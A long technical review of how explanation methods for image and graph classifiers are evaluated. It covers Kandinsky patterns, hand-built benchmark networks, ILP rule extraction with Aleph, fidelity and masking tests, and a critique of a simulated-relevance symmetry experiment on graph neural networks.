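Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, used the same idea to test explanations. They generated images of birds made of separate parts, such as beaks and wings, so that they could remove one part and leave the rest of the bird as it was. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the method to black-and-white images, tables and time series. They calculate the importance of a part S in an image x from the output f of the network:

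importance of S = f(x) − f(x without S)

Removing part of an image and measuring how the output changes tests the network's behaviour directly, so the result doesn't depend on whether the network learned the label rule. With photographs, whatever replaces the removed part may also affect the output. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared nine explanation methods with importance values obtained this way and found significant limitations.

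Removing single parts can also mislead. Suppose a network answers "yes" if a figure contains a red circle, and the figure contains two. Removing either one doesn't change the answer, so both get an importance of zero, even though the answer depends entirely on them. To detect this, the tester would have to remove both at once, and the number of combinations to try grows quickly with the number of objects. In a universe where every figure has exactly four objects, removing one also produces a figure that the label rule was not meant to cover. Repainting or replacing an object avoids this last problem.

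### A correct rule can be an unfaithful explanation

The scores so far compare networks with the label rule. An explanation also states a rule, which can be wrong in different ways from the network. The next table uses the balanced test with negatives drawn from all 441 combinations.

| Network computes | Method states | Accuracy | Fidelity | Rule recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label rule | Label rule | 100% | 100% | Yes |
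| Broad hypothesis | Broad hypothesis | 93.9% | 100% | No |
| Broad hypothesis | Label rule | 93.9% | 93.9% | Yes |
| Label rule | Broad hypothesis | 100% | 93.9% | No |

If the network computes the broad hypothesis but the method states the label rule, the method misdescribes the network on the same figures that the network misclassifies, so the stated rule matches the labels. A researcher who checks the stated rule only against the label rule will call the explanation correct, although it hides the mistake it should reveal. This can happen if the method learns its rule from the original labels instead of the network's outputs, or if the researcher picks the most sensible-looking of several candidate rules. A fidelity of 93.9% might not raise suspicion, but it would drop to 50% on a test whose negatives are all near misses.

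When the method states the broad hypothesis, rule recovery fails, but that alone doesn't show whether the network or the method is at fault. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) discusses this problem for explanations that give each feature an importance score. Some studies treat scores derived from the function that generated the labels as correct. In the paper's example, those scores don't match how a trained network divides the data, so a method that described the network accurately would be penalized.

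An explanation can mislead people even if its fidelity is perfect, as Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved in *How do I fool you?* They measure fidelity over the distribution of the data, so an explanation can replace the features a classifier uses with others that correlate with them. To test the effect on people, they built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, then produced an explanation that left both out and used features such as earlier jail terms. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier if they saw this explanation than if they saw the classifier's own rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani call an explanation misleading if it leads people to the wrong decision about trust. That isn't quite the same as stating a wrong rule, but correlated features can cause both.

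The equivalent in a Kandinsky test would be a set of figures in which every circle is red and nothing else is. The rules "there is a circle" and "there is a red object" then give the same answer on every figure, so both have perfect fidelity to a network that uses only colour. The grey cubes in CLEVR-Hans create the same ambiguity during training. A figure containing only a blue circle would show which rule the network follows, but the tester would have to add it to the original set. A fidelity score therefore means little unless the researcher also states which figures it covers.

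If the stated rule and the network agree on every possible figure, they compute the same function, but the network may still reach its answers in a different way. In four-object figures, for instance, it might check for at least three circles or for at most one object that is not a circle. Both checks give the same answer on every such figure, so comparing inputs and outputs cannot show which one the network uses.

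### Networks with a known function

A tester can rule out the network as the source of a wrong explanation by building the network by hand. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) do this for attribution methods in *XAI-Units*. They point out that importance scores derived from artificial data needn't match an imperfect trained model, and that different models can fit the same data. So they pair most of their data sets with a network whose weights they set themselves, which classifies its data perfectly by a known mechanism. In one case they traced an unexpected result to a discrepancy in the code of a widely used software library.

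Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) apply the idea to image classifiers in a benchmark called *BEAM*. They build either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, a type of network that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. They then derive the correct explanations from the network itself. In their view, many earlier studies relied on guesses.

Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) describe an earlier version for convolutional networks in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*. They use small images divided into a grid of nine cells, each of which can contain a simple visual pattern, which they call a concept. The early layers detect the concepts, and the later layers combine them with logic. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. A unit with two inputs of weight 1 and a constant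 of −1 computes "and", because its output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Changing the constant to 0 gives "or". A unit with one input of weight −1 and a constant of 1 computes "not".

They built five classes from these units. Two require the concept in one particular cell, and one requires it in two cells. The fourth requires it in exactly one of two cells, which the network computes as "A or B, and not both". The fifth requires that four cells not contain it. The builders know why the networks classify their test images with essentially no error.

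Fourteen attribution methods were then applied to the networks. They were scored from 0 to 1, taking into account whether a pixel counted for or against the class. Integrated Gradients scored 0.94 and Gradient × Input 0.90, while Grad-CAM scored 0.46 and LIME 0.41. Grad-CAM highlighted every instance of a concept, including those in cells that the later layers ignored. For the "exactly one" class, the absent concept matters as much as the present one, but only three methods showed both, and only partly. No method fully showed that an image belonged to the last class because something was missing. Methods that work backwards through the network tend to skip inactive units, including those for an absent concept.

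In *BEAM*, Brandt and colleagues again found that explanation methods highlight all instances of a concept even when only some contribute, and don't show when an image belongs to a class because a feature is absent. The methods also explained non-linear relationships between input and output incorrectly, and their fidelity differed between pixels that counted for a class and pixels that counted against it. The finding about absence matters most for Kandinsky patterns, because "no object is yellow" is an ordinary label rule.

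The ranking of methods is less certain than these failures, because knowing what a network computes doesn't determine what the correct map looks like. In the 2023 version, Brandt and colleagues list several sets of pixels that could count as the explanation and choose the ones that contributed to the score of the true class. To get the correct map, they multiply the influence of each pixel by its value. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients do something very similar, so part of these two methods' lead may come from that choice. Lee and colleagues have the same difficulty. Their package can build a network for any formula made of "and", "or" and "not", but it supplies correct importance scores only for plain "and" and plain "or". A stated rule is easier to check, because for a formula with a manageable number of inputs, a tester can try every combination and see whether the rule and the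 network ever disagree.

Hand-built networks are also much tidier than trained ones, and Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up realism to get a known answer. A method could pass on a network with one unit per concept and fail on a trained network that spreads each concept over many units. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes two ways to make networks with a known answer without setting each weight by hand. Researchers can write a simple program and compile it into a network's weights, or they can train a conventional network in a way that forces it to follow an explanation chosen in advance. The second approach keeps more of the untidiness of ordinary training, but researchers then have to check that the training had the intended effect.

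With any of these techniques, a tester could deliberately build a network that computes a wrong rule. For the two-pairs pattern, the network would follow the broad hypothesis, and the explanation method would receive its outputs on figures that include near misses. The correct explanation would then be the broad hypothesis, and a method that returned the label rule would fail.

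## Can a logical rule be extracted from a trained image classifier?

Researchers have extracted logical rules from ordinary trained image classifiers, and on simple tasks some of these rules agree with the network on more than 99% of images. But these experiments used faces, road scenes, crockery and medical images instead of Kandinsky patterns, and in only one of the tasks do the labels follow a rule that anyone could write down.

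The main difficulty is that inductive logic programming (ILP) learns from facts such as colour(a,red), whereas an image classifier works with pixels and activations, the numbers its units produce for a given image. For a Kandinsky figure, a researcher could take the facts from the program that generated it. But a rule learned from those facts and the network's outputs could have high fidelity even if nothing inside the network corresponds to "red" or "circle". High fidelity alone would therefore not meet the aim of explanation that Müller and Holzinger describe, which is to find areas of activation in the network that correspond to the concepts in the statement.

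### From activations to facts

Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, obtain the facts from the network itself. They start with a list of concepts that people have named, and train a small detector for each. At every location in an image, a convolutional layer produces a list of numbers, one per filter. Call this list v. The detector for a concept c consists of a second list v_c and a threshold t_c, and it reports the concept wherever

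⟨v_c, v⟩ > t_c

The angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add the results". With two filters, v = (3, 1), v_c = (1, −1) and a threshold of 1, the sum is 3 − 1 = 2, so the concept counts as present. The vector v_c is a direction in the space of activations, and the detector measures how far v extends in that direction. Training a detector requires images in which the concept's pixels are marked, but it does not change the network's weights. Repeated training runs gave somewhat different directions for the same concept, so Rabold and colleagues scaled them to equal length and averaged them.

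Next, they run the detectors on an image and turn the results into facts in the form Aleph needs, such as contains(f,a), isa(a,nose) and top_of(a,b). For each concept, they keep the largest connected region the detector finds and use its centre as the part's position. They then work out relations from these positions. Part A counts as being above part B if it is higher up and the horizontal distance between them is at most twice the vertical distance. "Left of" works the same way with the directions exchanged, so a part can be both above and to the left of another.

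The labels are the network's own predictions. Rabold and colleagues select the 50 images from each predicted class on which the network's confidence was closest to 0.5, because these images show where the boundary between the two classes lies. Aleph then learns its clauses from these 100 images.

### Faces with misplaced parts

Rabold and colleagues tested the method on a task they call Picasso. Its images are collages of a human face, with eyes, nose and mouth pasted onto skin-like texture. In positive images the parts are in their natural places, and in negative images they are swapped. The parts in both classes come from the same pool of photographs, so the look of a nose or a mouth does not indicate the class. The task has a known rule about the arrangement of a few recognisable parts, though it is not a Kandinsky pattern.

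The experiment used three convolutional networks already trained on photographs (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50) and trained them further on 18,002 collages. All three exceeded 99% accuracy on 1,998 test images. The concept detectors for eyes, nose and mouth were much less precise. Their overlap with the correct regions was above 0.22 in every case, where 1 is a perfect match. The method can tolerate poor outlines because it uses only the centre of each region.

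For VGG16, Aleph returned a single clause:

```
face(F) :- contains(F,A), isa(A,nose), contains(F,B), isa(B,mouth),
           top_of(A,B), contains(F,C), top_of(C,A).
```

An image is a face if it contains a nose above a mouth and some third part above the nose. The last column of the table can be calculated from the fidelity scores and the number of test images.

| Network | Conditions on the nose, the mouth and a third part | Fidelity | Disagreements in 1,998 images |
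|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Nose above mouth, third part above nose | 99.60% | 8 |
| AlexNet | Third part above nose and mouth, and left of nose | 99.05% | 19 |
| ResNeXt-50 | Nose above mouth, third part above nose | 99.75% | 5 |

The 100 images used to learn the rules appear to be among the 1,998 used to measure fidelity. The overlap matters little, because even if all 19 of AlexNet's disagreements fell on the other 1,898 images, fidelity would still be 99.0%.

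The VGG16 clause doesn't mention eyes, but it may still be equivalent to the label rule. Two eyes, a nose and a mouth can fill the four places in a face in 12 ways, if we treat the eyes as interchangeable. Only the natural arrangement has a nose above a mouth and something above the nose, so the clause is equivalent to the label rule if the parts only trade places. If parts could appear anywhere, the two would differ, because the clause would accept a face with one eye on the chin.

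AlexNet's rule is harder to read correctly. It doesn't require the nose to be above the mouth. If the two are swapped, the left eye is still above both, so only the "left of" condition can exclude the face. The eye is also still further left than the nose, so the condition would hold in the everyday sense. It can fail under Rabold and colleagues' definition, because the nose is now so far below the eye that the vertical distance may be more than twice the horizontal one. The fidelity score suggests that the rule does exclude swapped faces this way. If all 11 wrong arrangements are equally common, about 91 test images have the nose and mouth swapped, and a rule that accepted them all would disagree with the network far more than 19 times.

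### Rules first, names later

Rabold and colleagues need a list of concepts before they start, so their rules can't include any concept missing from the list. In *ERIC*, Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) instead first learn rules about the network's filters, which they call kernels, and then look for names for the filters.

ERIC turns each kernel into a logical atom, a symbol that is either true or false. For each image, it adds up the sizes of all the kernel's activations, and the atom is true if this total is higher than the kernel's average total over the training images. A decision tree then learns to predict the network's output from these atoms, and each path through the tree becomes a rule. Finally, a person names a kernel by looking at the ten images that activate it most strongly.

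Townsend and colleagues used photographs of five kinds of road scene, with no known label rule. They trained VGG16 on each of the ten possible sets of three classes. On validation images, the extracted rules were on average about 10 percentage points less accurate than the network. The best rule set, for desert roads, forest roads and streets, reached 90.3% on the test images, compared with 94.7% for the network. It contained 25 rules built from 33 different atoms, each a kernel's atom or its negation. For driveways, forest roads and streets, the rules reached 69.6%, compared with 90.9% for the network. Deeper trees gave higher fidelity but longer rules, and extracting rules from several layers at once made the rule set grow exponentially.

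Once its kernels are named, one of the rules classifies a scene as a street if there is a crowd and no grass. People wouldn't normally define a street this way, but the rule works fairly well when the only alternatives are deserts and forests. It also accounts for one of the network's errors, since both classified a picture of a forest with people and no grass as a street. Some kernels were harder to name. Townsend and colleagues called one "grey" and another "TreesMisc", and they acknowledge that a kernel may not correspond to a single concept.

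The atoms can express absence, which attribution maps handle badly, but they don't encode position or number. A figure with a red circle to the left of a blue square would produce much the same totals as its mirror image, and therefore the same atoms. ERIC could express the two-pairs rule only if the network already had kernels that respond to pairs.

In a follow-up paper, *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022) made the naming more systematic. For each kernel, they combined the activation maps of the ten images that activated it most strongly into one "fingerprint", which shows where in the image the kernel tends to respond. This works because their images, front-facing portraits and chest X-rays, were aligned. The objects in Kandinsky figures are scattered, so a fingerprint would probably be a blur.

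On the portraits, which the network sorted by gender, the network was 93.0% accurate and the rules were 87.3% accurate, with 91.1% fidelity. If all three figures refer to the same images, we can calculate how often the rules reproduce the network's errors. The rules and the network disagree on 8.9% of the images. Since the network is 5.7 points more accurate, only the network is right on 7.3% of the images and only the rules are right on 1.6%. The network is wrong on 7.0%, so the rules make the same mistake on 5.4%, about three quarters of the network's errors. This is better evidence that the rules describe the network than the 91.1% alone, because rules that described only the labels would not repeat its mistakes. However, Ngan and colleagues had trained the network so that each class relied on a few kernels, which makes it easier to explain than an ordinary network.

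Rules that join conditions only with "and" may be a poor fit for neural networks. According to *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020), many different inputs can activate a hidden unit, so a single such rule usually describes it badly. The paper instead uses M-of-N rules, which are true if at least M of N conditions hold. For a Kandinsky figure with four objects, "at least three are circles" is an M-of-N rule. Expressing it using only "and" would take four rules, one for each choice of three objects.

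*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview, describes a similar method called NeSyFOLD, which also turns the filters of the last convolutional layer into true-or-false values, then learns rules that can have exceptions. Vision transformers lack filters that can serve as ready-made concept detectors, so a related method, NeSyViT, adds a layer of concepts to the transformer and trains it. The resulting rules describe the transformer with this extra layer, which may not behave exactly like the original.

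### Relations between filters

*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) describes CoReX, which treats each filter as a concept and leaves the naming for later, as ERIC does. CoReX also records where concepts are and uses ILP to learn relations between them, like Rabold and colleagues' method.

To find the concepts, CoReX uses concept relevance propagation, an extension of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. At each backward step, the original method divides relevance among the units by the formula

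R_i = Σ_j ( a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj ) R_j

where R_i is the relevance of unit i, a_i is its activation, and w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer. If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit whose relevance is 8, they receive 6 and 2. Concept relevance propagation adds a filter to this process. At a chosen layer, it sets the relevance of every filter except one to zero and then continues backwards to the pixels. The result is a map of where that one filter mattered for the decision. A standard relevance map mixes the contributions of all the filters.

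CoReX keeps the filters whose relevance exceeds a threshold, outlines each filter's region, and records relations between the regions, such as "above", "right of" or "contains". It also records whether each filter's relevance counted for or against the class. Aleph then learns rules from these facts and the network's outputs.

Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on Picasso, on photographs of women and men, on teapots and vases, and on images of healthy and cancerous tissue. They used VGG16 for the first three tasks and ResNet-50 for the tissue images. None of the images are Kandinsky figures, and only Picasso has a known label rule. Fidelity was between 98.6% and 100%.

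The Picasso results show that a high fidelity score reveals little about the form of a rule. Rabold and colleagues' single clause reached 99.60% for VGG16. CoReX reached 99.8% on test images for a network of the same type, but its rules involved 31 filters, and the rule that covered the most images ("face, if concept 282 is above concept 396") applied to only 62 of the 250 faces. A reader could recognise the label rule in the first explanation but would see a long list of special cases in the second. Finzel and colleagues also appear to have measured fidelity on the images from which Aleph learned the rules. Aleph keeps adding clauses until it has covered every positive example, so a high score on those images is expected. Popper, another ILP program, reached only 84.6% to 89.0% on Picasso.

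High fidelity may also be easier to achieve with CoReX than it seems. The method calculates relevance backwards from the network's output, so the signs recorded in the facts may carry some information about the output that the rule has to predict. This could help explain why Popper, in one of its two settings, needed only two or three filters to match at least 99.75% of the network's decisions on the photographs of women and men. Rabold and colleagues' detectors avoid this problem because they use only activations from inside the network.

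Finzel and colleagues also asked four bird experts to rank explanations of a network that sorted bird species. The experts preferred explanations that combined heatmaps with rules over heatmaps or rules alone. They agreed moderately well with one another about sparrows but poorly about blackbirds. Their rankings measure how useful the explanations seemed, not whether the rules were right.

### The same answers by another route

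All of these rules are surrogates, simpler models that imitate a network's outputs, and the main objection to them is that the network may reach the same answers in a different way. In Picasso, for example, the pasted parts sit in roughly the same places in every image, so a network could check for a nose near the centre of the picture and a mouth below the centre, without comparing the two. Its outputs would match the rule "the nose is above the mouth and something is above the nose" on every test image. Moving the whole face to a corner of the picture would distinguish the two methods, because the relations stay the same while the absolute positions change.

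Concept detectors face a similar objection. If a detector can find noses from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about noses, but later layers may not use it. Rabold and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts they chose may not match the features the network relies on.

A result from CoReX shows that the choice of rule can be arbitrary. In the photographs of women and men, one rule relied on an artefact at the border of an image. Finzel and colleagues prevented Aleph from using that concept, and Aleph found other rules that covered all the previous examples except the one with the artefact, with no other loss of fidelity. The network had not changed, so for all but that one image, fidelity gave no reason to prefer either set of rules as a description of the network.

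Masking partly answers this objection because it changes the network instead of only comparing outputs. Finzel and colleagues first set all the filters below the relevance threshold to zero and measured how well the network still classified. They then also set the filters that appeared in the rules to zero. If the network relies on those filters, its performance should fall. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted images that are positive with the share of positive images that are accepted, and a perfect score is 1.

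| Images | Filters in the rules | F1 with irrelevant filters masked | F1 with the rules' filters masked too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso, training | 44 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Picasso, test | 31 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Women, training | 10 | 0.991 | 0.944 |
| Women, test | 10 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots, training | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cancerous tissue, test | 7 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

Half of the Picasso test images are faces, so a network that called every image a face would score 0.667. The masked network scored almost exactly the same, which makes its drop more serious than it looks. At least on Picasso, the network seems to depend on the filters in the rules.

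The other results are less convincing. Masking the filters in the teapot rules didn't change the score, so the remaining filters were enough for the task. The network may still normally use the masked filters, since others may do the same job. On the photographs of women, the score dropped by at most 0.063. Finzel and colleagues think that these drops are notable given how few filters they masked, and that the results strongly support their hypothesis overall. But the experiment lacks a control. Showing that the filters in the rules are special would require masking equally many relevant filters outside the rules and finding a smaller drop. On Picasso, masking any 44 relevant filters might lower the score as much.

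Masking also tests only the concepts in a rule, not how the rule combines them. A network with its nose filters masked would fail on Picasso whether it compares the positions of the nose and mouth or checks each position separately. Testing the relation requires images that show the same parts in new arrangements, or in the same arrangement at a new place.

### Tests on Kandinsky patterns

Such images are easy to make with a Kandinsky generator, but few researchers have tested ordinary convolutional networks or vision transformers on Kandinsky patterns, and published work that extracts a rule from such a network is hard to find. *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2023) compares a system that learns logical rules directly with two baselines on classifying Kandinsky patterns. The first baseline is ResNet-18, a convolutional network, trained for 300 epochs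 (passes through the training data). The second feeds the output of an object detector into a small neural network.

The closest recent evidence on vision transformers comes from other geometric images. *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts* (2025) measured accuracy on seven classes of concept but did not extract rules. Two transformers were at least as accurate as children aged three to six, but less accurate than adults, in every class. No transformer or convolutional model exceeded 33% on symmetrical figures, although that class contained the fewest concepts. Symmetry is one of the Gestalt concepts in Müller and Holzinger's list, so Kandinsky patterns based on it might be difficult for these networks.

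*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) produces rules for the two-pairs pattern, but its system appears to learn them directly from the images, not from a trained classifier. The system invents its own predicates, and a language model then suggests what they mean. The paper rates rules by precision, the share of accepted figures that are truly positive. Two rules had precisions of 0.5 and 0.75 because they described only the pair with different colours. The paper describes another rule, with a precision of 1, as requiring one pair with the same colour but different shapes, and another pair with the same colour and shape. Read literally, this description would accept a red circle and a red square with two blue triangles, which breaks the label rule. Either the description doesn't match what the rule computes, or the test contained no figures of this kind.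 Naming predicates afterwards can therefore introduce an error that precision doesn't measure.

Rabold and colleagues' method would need some changes to work on the two-pairs pattern. The generator could supply as many marked images as the concept detectors need, which would remove one of the method's main burdens. But the method assumes a fixed number of each part, with one nose, one mouth and two eyes per image, whereas a Kandinsky figure may contain no red circles or four of them. Keeping only the largest region for each concept would discard the repeated objects that make up a pair. The method would also have to establish that "red" and "circle" belong to the same object, because separate detectors for colour and shape do not show which red region is the circle.

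## What did the symmetry test for graph neural networks show?

A graph stores each object's properties together, which avoids the problem of matching colours to shapes. In their 2022 paper on graph neural networks, Finzel and colleagues turned Kandinsky figures into graphs and used ILP to learn rules about symmetry. Several rules identified a relevant property, that two objects are at the same height. But the experiment can't show what a network had learned, because the researchers wrote the relevance scores themselves instead of taking them from an explanation of a trained network.

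### From a figure to a graph

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. Each object in a figure becomes a node with a shape, colour, size and position, and an edge between two objects can record a spatial relation, such as "left of". A figure with four objects has four nodes and up to six edges. If the generator supplies the graph, the network doesn't have to recognise objects in an image, so the test measures only how the network combines their properties.

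A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each node and updates the lists in rounds. If h_v is the list for node v, each round has two steps:

a_v = AGGREGATE { h_u : u is a neighbour of v }

new h_v = COMBINE ( h_v , a_v )

The first step merges the neighbours' lists, and the second merges the result with the node's own list. After two rounds, a node's list also reflects its neighbours' neighbours. To classify the whole figure, the network merges the lists of all the nodes and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

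Suppose a figure contains two identical circles at (−3, 2) and (3, 2), with the first coordinate measured from a vertical mirror axis. After one round, each node has both positions. If the network adds the horizontal coordinates and subtracts the vertical ones, it gets 0 and 0, so the circles mirror each other. If the right circle moves up to (3, 4), the second result is no longer 0. The task is harder with four objects because each node has three neighbours and only one is its mirror partner.

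The way a network merges lists limits the rules it can learn. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* that averaging preserves only the proportions of different neighbours, and taking the maximum preserves only which kinds occur. Neither method can distinguish one red and one blue neighbour from two of each, but adding the lists can, which matters for any label rule that involves counting.

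### Symmetrical figures and their perturbed versions

The label rule in the test is "the figure is vertically symmetrical". Each object needs a partner that looks the same, at the same height on the other side of the axis. Finzel and colleagues chose symmetry because people can define it easily and it helps pathologists distinguish cancerous from non-cancerous tissue. Symmetry can also break down gradually, as it does when a disease progresses.

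They made non-symmetrical figures by adding random noise to both coordinates of each object. The noise had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the difference in height between two partners has a standard deviation of about 0.14. If a figure is one unit wide, about half of the pairs would differ in height by less than a tenth of its width. These figures are near misses, although the paper describes them as the plainly different "false" type.

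### From relevance scores to rules

The method works on sub-graphs, each containing some of a figure's objects and some of the edges between them. Finzel and colleagues generated every sub-graph with one to four objects. Each node and edge has a relevance score, and the scores in a sub-graph add up to a total between 0 and 1.

Normally, an explainer would supply these scores. GNNExplainer, for example, looks for the part of a graph that carries the most information about the network's prediction. GNN-LRP applies Layer-wise Relevance Propagation to walks, which are routes from node to node along the edges. In this experiment, the researchers instead assigned the scores they would expect from a good explainer for a network that classifies correctly. They gave more relevance to equal coordinates and horizontal or vertical edges in symmetrical figures, and to unequal coordinates and diagonal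 edges in non-symmetrical ones. Sub-graphs without edges received lower totals, because colour, shape and size were supposed to matter little.

A threshold then divided the sub-graphs into "more relevant" and "less relevant". The researchers translated each one into Prolog facts, which look roughly like this for the two circles in the example:

```
contains(g,a).  is_a(a,circle).  has_coordinates(a,-3,2).
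contains(g,b).  is_a(b,circle).  has_coordinates(b,3,2).
left_of(a,b).
```

Aleph, the ILP program, received the more relevant sub-graphs as positive examples and the less relevant ones as negative examples. Sub-graphs from both symmetrical and non-symmetrical figures could be positive examples, so a learned rule describes what makes a sub-graph relevant, not which figures are symmetrical. Finzel and colleagues state that they were not trying to build a surrogate for a network, and their rules solve neither of Müller and Holzinger's two problems. The rules' fidelity to a network can't be measured because there are no network outputs to compare them with.

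They ran the experiment at four levels of description:

| Level | Relations that the facts can express |
|---|---|
| Single objects | None |
| X-axis | Left of, right of |
| Y-axis | Above, below |
| Alignment | Eight directions, such as top-left and middle-right |

Objects keep their coordinates even at the first level, so a rule can require equal heights without using any of these relations.

### What the rules contained

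Finzel and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and discuss nine of the resulting rules. They report how many sub-graphs some of the rules cover, but not how accurate the rules are on new figures. The positive and negative examples were most evenly balanced at a threshold of 0.25 for single objects and 0.55 for the other levels.

Three of the rules require two objects to have the same vertical coordinate, which is the property the researchers had hoped to find. The rule from the alignment level covered 98 sub-graphs of symmetrical figures, the one from the x-axis level covered only symmetrical examples, and the one from the single-object level covered four symmetrical examples. For non-symmetrical figures, a rule from the alignment level required one object to be placed diagonally relative to another, also as expected. A rule with several diagonals covered both symmetrical and non-symmetrical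 examples.

The equal-height test is still much less strict than the label rule. A red circle and a blue square at the same height pass it, and so does a figure in which only one of the two pairs is aligned. The test worked well here partly because the facts contain exact coordinates. After random noise, two objects almost never have exactly the same height, so a single equality test separates the two kinds of figure. Coordinates measured from an image would contain small errors, so the test would need a tolerance.

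Colour also appeared in the rules, although the scores were designed to make it unimportant. The alignment rule that covered 98 sub-graphs required a yellow object, as did a y-axis rule with the same coverage. Both were learned at a threshold of 0.25, where there were few negative examples. A y-axis rule learned at 0.55 did not mention colour, and Finzel and colleagues conclude that balancing the examples helps to avoid such noise. But an x-axis rule learned at 0.55 required one yellow object and one blue one.

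Aleph can include irrelevant colours in its rules because the facts it is given show which sub-graphs passed the threshold but not the scores of individual nodes and edges. A colour that happens to occur in relevant sub-graphs therefore looks as useful as a position. If the same method returned "yellow" for a real network, a researcher could not conclude that the network uses colour.

### A test on two figures?

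The published numbers suggest that all the rules came from only two figures. A figure with four objects contains six pairs, four triples and one set of four. Each can appear with any selection of its edges, which gives 6 × 2 + 4 × 8 + 1 × 64 = 108 sub-graphs. A symmetrical figure and one perturbed version would therefore give 216, the number of examples that Finzel and colleagues report for each level with relations. They also report drawing eight noise values in total, enough for the coordinates of one four-object figure.

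The coverage of the rules fits too. Suppose the symmetrical figure has two yellow triangles and two blue circles. Then 100 of its 108 sub-graphs contain a pair of partners, and 98 of those also contain a yellow object. Another rule, from the single-object level, involves a circle and covers 12 symmetrical and 12 non-symmetrical examples. There are 15 ways to choose one or more of the four objects, and 12 of them include a circle. The rule covers 24 examples in all, but the paper gives a total of 20 for that level, so the total is probably a mistake. Two figures with 15 choices each would give 30 examples.

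If this reconstruction is right, "yellow" simply describes half the objects in one drawing. The equal-height condition is more likely to apply to other figures, since it follows from the definition of symmetry, but the experiment didn't test whether it does.

### What the simulated scores can support

According to the abstract, the extracted concepts are "representative of what a GNN has learned". But in the discussion section, the researchers make this claim only on the condition that the scores come from an explainer, and they acknowledge that they had used only the scores that people would expect. A *Correction* (Finzel, Saranti and colleagues, 2022) published the following month only restored a missing subtitle and corrected one author's affiliation.

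The researchers gave high relevance to equal coordinates, so Aleph would have found equal coordinates in the highly relevant sub-graphs whether a network had learned symmetry, colour or nothing. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that ILP can turn suitable scores into readable rules. Checking this separately could help researchers identify which step was responsible if the whole method later failed on a trained network. The colour conditions show that translating scores into rules can introduce errors even when the scores are exactly as intended.

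Finzel and colleagues wrote that they had begun experiments with a trained graph network and real explainers. A published follow-up that applies the method to the explainers' outputs is hard to find.

### Scores from real explainers

Later results give reason to doubt that real scores would resemble the simulated ones. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) tests explainers on artificial graphs in which the researchers know which nodes carry the signal. The table shows the share of relevance that two explainers assigned to the correct nodes for four types of planted signal.

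| Planted signal | GNNExplainer | Layer-wise Relevance Propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Needle | 16.7% | 65.1% |
| Hub | 67.6% | 92.4% |
| Pathway | 49.5% | 71.8% |
| Cascade | 48.2% | 77.4% |

For the needle signal, GNNExplainer ranked a correct node first in 90% of cases but placed more than four fifths of the relevance elsewhere. That would be a serious problem for the symmetry method. The method adds up all the scores in a sub-graph, so many small scores on irrelevant nodes could lift the wrong sub-graphs above the threshold.

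Researchers also have to decide how to define the relevance of a sub-graph. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) compares two definitions for methods that assign relevance to walks. The first adds up the relevance of walks that stay inside the sub-graph, and the second also includes walks that visit it but don't stay inside. Suppose the relevance of all walks adds up to 1, of which 0.5 belongs to walks inside a pair of circles, 0.2 to walks that never touch the circles, and 0.3 to walks that cross between the circles and other objects. The pair's relevance is 0.5 under the first definition and 0.8 under the second, so a threshold of 0.55 would make it a negative example under the first and a positive example under the second.

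Other researchers have avoided this difficulty by learning rules from a network's classifications, which is Problem 2. *Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability* (2021), published before the symmetry test, uses the graphs that a trained network assigns to a category as positive examples and the rest as negative examples. A fidelity score measures how reliable the learned description is. The paper's example uses molecules that may cause mutations. Chemists know some of the important structures in these molecules, but no complete rule for the labels.

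*Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2024) uses artificial graphs with a planted house shape, on which the trained network reached 97% test accuracy. The paper's reference descriptions include one with all six edges of the house and another based on what a network with two rounds of updates can detect. The second is useful because a network with few rounds may be unable to compute the full label rule, however well it is trained.

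### TreeX and the "exactly two" rule

Lu and colleagues applied their explanation method, TreeX, to a network trained on graphs with a known label rule, though the graphs are not Kandinsky figures. In the data set, BAMultiShapes, each graph has 40 nodes and a random background, and may also contain a house, a grid, a wheel or a combination of these. The label is positive if the graph contains exactly two of these shapes. Half of the 1,000 graphs are positive, and the network classified all of them correctly, both positive and negative, including the 100 test graphs.

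TreeX finds its own concepts. Within each graph, it groups nodes that have similar lists of numbers after the network's updates and collects the edges around each group into a small sub-graph. It then groups similar sub-graphs from all the training graphs and treats each group as a concept, represented by one typical sub-graph. Next, it learns rules about which concepts are present or absent. Finally, it weights the rules so that together they reproduce the network's raw class scores as closely as possible.

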